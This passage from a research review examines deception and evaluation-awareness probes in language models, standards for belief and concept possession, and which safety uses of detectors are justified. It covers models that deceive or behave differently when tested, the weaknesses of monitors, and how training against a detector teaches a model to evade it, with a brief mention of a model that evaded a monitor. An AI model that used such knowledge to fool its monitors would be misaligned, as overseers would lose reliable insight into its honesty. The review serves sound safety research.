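To find this signal without labels from the new tasks, they had a language model look at the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, describe the contrast, and rate how well it would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the best ratings had AUROCs of 0.881 and 0.662. The descriptions helped to choose between directions when the examples alone could not settle the choice, although they closed only a quarter of the gap for underperformance. The experiment used one model and one training dataset. GPT-4o had labelled the replies as honest or deceptive from their text, so the shared signal may reflect what looks deceptive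 to a reader.

Al Zami and colleagues split lying into two parts and looked for a direction for each, since someone who falsely denies knowing an answer both knows it and says they don't. To find a "persona direction", they subtracted the model's average activation in 13 honest roles from its average in 12 deceptive ones. To find a "knowledge direction", they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places. They inserted the same denial as the reply to every question and compared the average activations for the two groups.

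The persona direction worked well across different kinds of lies on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with an average AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on instructions. On Qwen2.5-72B it was worse than chance. It also failed on Llama's identical "I do not know the answer" replies, where its AUROC of 0.721 was within the range for 95% of random directions, which went up to 0.733.

The knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the same replies. It also exceeded the random range on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma (0.585 against 0.622), which had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction might still reflect the subject of the question. But the two groups differ by definition in whether the model knows the answer, and the knowledge direction comes closer to that feature than the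 persona direction does.

Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at strict thresholds, and none is ready to be used alone. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, the best detector caught 47% of the lies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, 100,000 replies would contain 100 lies. The detector would catch 47 of them and also flag 999 honest replies, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. These flags could still help an investigator decide which conversations to read first, but they could not support a confident claim that a particular model had lied.

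## What is claimed when a model is said to have a concept

The statement that a model "has" or "represents" a concept can express at least five claims, and researchers often offer evidence for one as if it supported another. For example, a company that uses a deception probe to choose which conversations to read first might cite the same AUROC as a researcher who concludes that a model knows when it is lying, although the researcher needs stronger evidence.

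### Five claims in one sentence

The table rewrites the sentence "The model has a concept of being tested" at five strengths.

| Claim | What the sentence then means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | On this dataset, a probe can separate test prompts from real-use prompts using the model's activations. | Accuracy on new prompts from the dataset, with a control for memorising |
| Tracking | The signal still follows whether a prompt is a test when format, topic, source and length vary independently. | Prompts that separate testing from each property that usually goes with it |
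| Use | The model behaves differently in tests partly because of this signal. | Interventions on the signal that change this behaviour and little else |
| Description | The signal stands for "the purpose of this prompt is to measure the model", and not for "a reader would take this for a test". | Cases on which the two descriptions disagree, and effects that the right one predicts |
| Reasoning | The model can think that it faces a test now or that another model faced one yesterday, and can draw conclusions from either. | New combinations and inferences, including in conversations that are not tests |

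Devbunova's standard probe supports only the decoding claim, because it tracked format rather than purpose when the two no longer matched. Heidari and colleagues' steering results are some evidence of use, since steering changed how much the models wrote about evaluation. But they do not show that a model behaves better when it detects a test, which is the kind of use that worries safety researchers.

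The claims get stronger down the table, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A model could use a signal that varies only with benchmark format, which would satisfy the use claim but not the tracking claim. A model could also reason well about tests even if nobody had found a signal for them.

### How the field grades evidence

The definition of a concept in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues requires more than decoding. A concept must be identifiable across contexts, meaning that its content stays the same, even if recognising it takes some interpretation. The word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the sentence, but the financial institution is the same concept wherever it comes up. A probe tested on one dataset gives little evidence of this stability.

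In their example, a neuron that stands for "blue" must be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero on other words, and changing its activation must move the model's output towards or away from blue things. This adds inactivity on other inputs to Freiesleben's two conditions. Barez and colleagues accept a probe as evidence that activations contain information about a property, and as a source of hypotheses. They do not accept a probe alone as evidence that the model uses the property, lacks it, or is safe.

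Amnesic probing is one test of use. It removes the probe's direction w from an activation h and checks whether the model's behaviour changes:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If an activation h is (7, 3) and the probe's direction w is (1, 1), then h·w is 10 and ‖w‖² is 2. Removing the component of h along w subtracts (10/2)w, or (5, 5), and leaves (2, −2), which scores 0 on the probe. If the model's behaviour then changes, this suggests that the model relied on something along w, though the removal may also have damaged other concepts. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still have used the information, because there may be another copy elsewhere.

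The survey proposes judging every claim about a network's internals on five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- Stability: whether the finding survives changes that should not matter, such as rewording the prompts.
- Causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
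- Human interpretability: whether the explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors.

Most of these have formulas. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in tests, and removing the model's direction for the concept of being tested lowers this by 20 points, to 60%. The necessity score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. If the removal also lowers accuracy by 20 points on arithmetic and 10 points on grammar, the specificity score is 20/(20 + 20 + 10) = 0.4, so most of the effect is on behaviour unrelated to refusing.

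An explanation can score well on these measures even if it identifies the wrong concept. The formulas define a behaviour by a set of prompts, so any confounders in those prompts can affect the scores. If every test prompt is in benchmark format, a direction for format could be necessary, specific and stable, and labelling it "being tested" could even help people predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who use probes try different distributions and search for confounders. But they place the first under completeness and the second under human interpretability, so a researcher could report a high causal score without doing either.

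A description may be incomplete even after careful causal work. In 2023, one team explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical tasks including modular addition. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them.

### Four standards for belief

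To believe it is being tested, a model must take it to be true that it is being tested. Representing the idea of a test is not enough, since a story about an exam could also make the model do that. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal representation should meet before we call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

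Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, because beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks, and true ones do this best. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe falsehoods. They rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to measure.

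Coherence requires the beliefs to fit together and to extend to logical combinations. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1 and "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" at most 0.9. It should also give the same probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

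Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. If true statements lie in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, the representation is not uniform, even though a separate probe could read each subject. Without uniformity, researchers could not read beliefs on subjects for which they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein add that what counts as uniform depends on the available tools. This would be an odd condition for having beliefs, since a model could start to meet it just because somebody invented a better probe. It makes more sense as a condition for when it is useful to speak of beliefs, which is closer to how they present it.

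The standard of use requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should become more likely to recommend a newspaper instead. This standard is the hardest to test because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, a model can use true beliefs to inform people or to mislead them, depending on whether it is honest.

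No single standard is enough. A probe can meet the standard of accuracy or coherence while tracking a property such as "true and easy to verify", which was a problem for the truth probes. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four standards together in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. The large models showed strong accuracy and moderate coherence, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects, and the results for single heads were particularly encouraging.

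Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results fit some philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by the role it plays. The evidence for uniformity is the most open to doubt, because a probe trained on varied data may add several narrower directions together, as the joint truth probes might have done. If a probe trained on one subject worked on all the others, that would be stronger evidence of a single representation.

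It is also unclear how much coherence is enough. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence by the formal standard it applies, and argues for studying the departures from coherence rather than abandoning the framework. That seems right, since people are not perfectly coherent either, but it sets no point below which a score would count against belief.

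Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a representation could meet all four standards without being a belief. It might instead be an acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Like beliefs, acceptances guide behaviour, apply to many subjects and have to be fairly consistent, but they vary with what is at stake, whereas beliefs respond to evidence.

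This distinction matters for the concept of being tested. A model might treat every high-stakes request as a test as a precaution. To find out, researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence of a test separately. Friedman and Duede think that probes are too coarse for this and that researchers should start from behaviour in many settings. But researchers could record a probe's score in those settings too, so the objection seems to apply more to the datasets than to probes.

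### Philosophical accounts of having a concept

The standards for belief concern whole statements. Philosophers have also proposed conditions for having one of the concepts that a statement contains.

Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), held that a concept can be defined by stating the condition for possessing it. To possess the concept "and", a thinker must find certain inferences compelling without deriving them from anything else. The thinker infers "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and infers each part from the combined statement. This condition is a procedural intension, since it specifies what the thinker does with the concept instead of listing the cases it covers.

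Such a condition is harder to write for the concept of being tested. We can't simply require the inference from "this is a test" to "the person asking may already know the answer", because a researcher can test a model on an unsolved problem. Someone who had only ever seen school exams might also believe that every test is graded and still have the concept. Quine's doubts about truth by meaning apply to any attempt to decide which inferences are essential. For concepts such as "red", Peacocke's condition also refers to the thinker's perceptual experiences, and it is controversial whether a neural network has any.

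Gareth Evans proposed a more general requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for any property G they have a concept of, and that b is F, for any object b they can think about. If a model can think about itself, another model and a student, and has the concepts of being tested and being tired, it should be able to think of each of the three as being tested and as being tired. Probes for evaluation awareness do not show whether a model meets this requirement, because they only test for a signal about the current prompt, and a model could have such a signal without being able to represent that a student is being tested.

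The generality constraint may seem too demanding for animals. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) draws on less demanding accounts, including Elisabeth Camp's. Camp imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. This suggests that the first dog has separate representations of the other dogs and of their roles, and can recombine them. Camp also requires that the animal can represent things that are not in front of it.

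Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels base their account of concepts on Alex, a parrot that could say whether two objects matched in colour or shape, even if it had never seen them before. On their view, having a concept of one colour requires also having concepts of a contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes, that can combine with the colours. By analogy, a model with a concept of being tested should distinguish tests from real use and, say, easy tasks from hard ones, and should handle all four combinations.

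Even by these modest standards, Boge is reluctant to credit neural networks with concepts, partly because of the kinds of mistakes they make and partly because there is little evidence that they are conscious. Boge says that they have "functional concept proxies" instead. These are parts of a network that sometimes give it the abilities that concepts give people, but that fail in some circumstances in ways that distinguish them from concepts. The term fits a signal that the model is being tested, if the signal works on ordinary prompts but fails on unusual ones. The boundary between proxies and concepts is less clear, since people also misapply their concepts in unfamiliar circumstances.

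A proxy can also be better than any concept we have. The horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by responding to cues from people, and researchers use its name for networks that succeed through shortcuts. Boge describes the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by tracking a real pattern that no human has a concept for. Its procedure would be reliable, but researchers would misdescribe it if they used familiar terms.

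David Chalmers shifted attention from single concepts to complete thoughts in a 2025 paper on "propositional interpretability". This approach aims to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. One of its central challenges is "thought logging", or recording all the relevant attitudes a system has over time. An entry might read "believes, with probability 0.8, that this conversation is a test".

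A probe's score gives much less information than such an entry. A model might represent being tested because it believes it is being tested, because it wonders whether it is, or because the user has asked it to imagine an exam. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to decode the model's attitude as well as the content, and determine whom the content is about.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

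One way to test whether a model has a concept is to ask it for a definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works better for people than for models, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. They call a small set of questions a keystone if a person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. Formally, an interpretation f marks each relevant string x as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a minimal set of strings for which any human interpretation that matches f* on S matches it everywhere.

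Suppose the only mistake people made in addition was forgetting to carry. The sum 27 + 15 would then be a keystone, since people who carry get 42 and people who forget to carry get 32. A learner who computes quus would also get 42, but would get 68 + 57 wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake Potemkin villages, when it passes a keystone test designed for people but applies the concept wrongly elsewhere.

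"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to apply the ones they had defined correctly. They misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. (The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1.) They failed 40% of the time both when writing new examples and when editing examples to fit or not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

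A second experiment tested whether models were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own text in a separate conversation. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, was inconsistent in under 2%. In a third experiment, models wrote new questions related to benchmark questions they had answered correctly, produced right and deliberately wrong answers to the new questions, and graded those answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time on average, and 33% of the time for o3-mini.

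Mancoridis and colleagues call the last result a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. That is true only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding of the concept, but a slip in arithmetic would also produce a disagreement. Other failures may have more to do with perception than with concepts, because tokens give models limited access to the sounds and spellings that rhymes depend on.

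The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the study did not measure how often people who give a correct definition then misapply it, and students often memorise definitions they cannot use. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, but this improved performance on further questions only modestly. The models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the results show that a model can state a description correctly and still sort cases by something else. This may also be true of the concept of being tested, since the models that Nayan and colleagues studied mistook benchmark format for evaluation.

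Whether such a model understands the concept depends partly on what we mean by understanding. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, compares two systems that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the time in a table of past observations, and the other calculates d = ½gt². On one test, the table is right 83% of the time, but the formula is right only 76% of the time because it ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with performance will favour the table, while someone who cares about internal structure will favour the formula, because only the formula represents how distance depends on time. The formula also gives a distance for 2.5 seconds (about 30.6 metres) even if the table has no entry for that time.

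Chen and colleagues do not choose between these accounts. They ask researchers to state whether a test score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it, and which system the claim is about. A model that has to answer at once may not recognise a test that it would recognise after reasoning in writing, so researchers making claims about evaluation awareness should specify whether they mean the model with or without written reasoning.

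### Which safety uses need which claims

Many safety uses of concept detectors do not require the model to understand anything. These uses differ in which inputs the detector and the concept must agree on, and in whether the detected signal must affect the model's behavior.

| Safety use | What has to hold | Definition it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring conversations | The detector and the concept agree on the conversations it will meet | Extension, limited to those conversations |
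| Steering a model | Changing the signal changes the target behaviour and little else | Procedure |
| Explaining a decision | The model used the signal in this case, and the description of it is correct | Procedure and description |
| Reporting that a model does not deceive | The detector would catch kinds of deception that nobody has seen | Extension over all relevant cases |
| Training a model against a detector | The detector and the concept still agree after the training | Extension over the changed model's activations |

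Monitoring is the easiest task. Suppose "looks like a benchmark" and "is a test" disagree on 0.1% of the messages a company receives. A detector that perfectly identifies messages that look like benchmarks will then be wrong about whether a message is a test 1,000 times in a million, which may be acceptable for deciding what to review. It does not matter whether the model uses the signal. Barez and colleagues defend the probe for sleeper agents on the grounds that its purpose is to detect triggered prompts, not to explain them.

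But messages change over time, and a monitor can stop working without raising an error, so somebody has to keep labelling recent samples to check it. An attacker can also look for messages on which the detector and the concept disagree and send only those, in which case the 0.1% figure does not apply to the attacker's messages.

Claiming that a model lacks a concept or mechanism requires much more evidence than claiming that it has one. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70%. Searching a sparse autoencoder's features can also miss a mechanism, because the autoencoder only approximates the model and may not include everything the model does. Barez and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to what the team examined, as in "no deception circuit was found within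 nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores".

A detector that reads conversations is limited by the kinds of deception it can recognise. Suppose it catches 80% of deceptive conversations and flags none of a sample of 500. If a fraction p of conversations are deceptive, the chance of seeing no flags is at most (1 − 0.8p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%. So, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.75% of such conversations are deceptive. But the 80% figure comes from kinds of deception that researchers already have examples of. If the detector catches only 5% of some new kind, up to 12% of conversations could contain it at the same confidence level, and if it catches none, the sample sets no limit.

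The claim "no deception was found" depends on which cases the researchers included in the examples they used to build and test the detector. Removing a mechanism does not settle whether the model is deceptive either, because another part of the network may take over its function.

Training a model against a detector can make the detector stop matching the concept it is meant to detect. Suppose honest replies have the activation (0, 0) and deceptive ones have (2, 2), and a detector flags any reply whose first number exceeds 1. Before training, the detector is always right. If training then penalises flags, the model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest, which gives (0, 0), or by deceiving with the activation (0, 2). The detector flags neither. Ordinary changes of inputs may or may not produce cases where two definitions of a concept give different answers, but this kind of training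 rewards the model for producing them.

The model that summarised loan applications did something similar in its text when it learned to evade the monitor. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may also learn to spread information across components or hide it in representations that are hard to read.

One precaution is to keep a second detector out of training and use it only for checking. It is most useful if it relies on different examples and a different part of the network, since a copy of the first detector would fail in the same way. Even then, low scores on both detectors would not prove that the model had become honest, because training might have changed something that neither measures.
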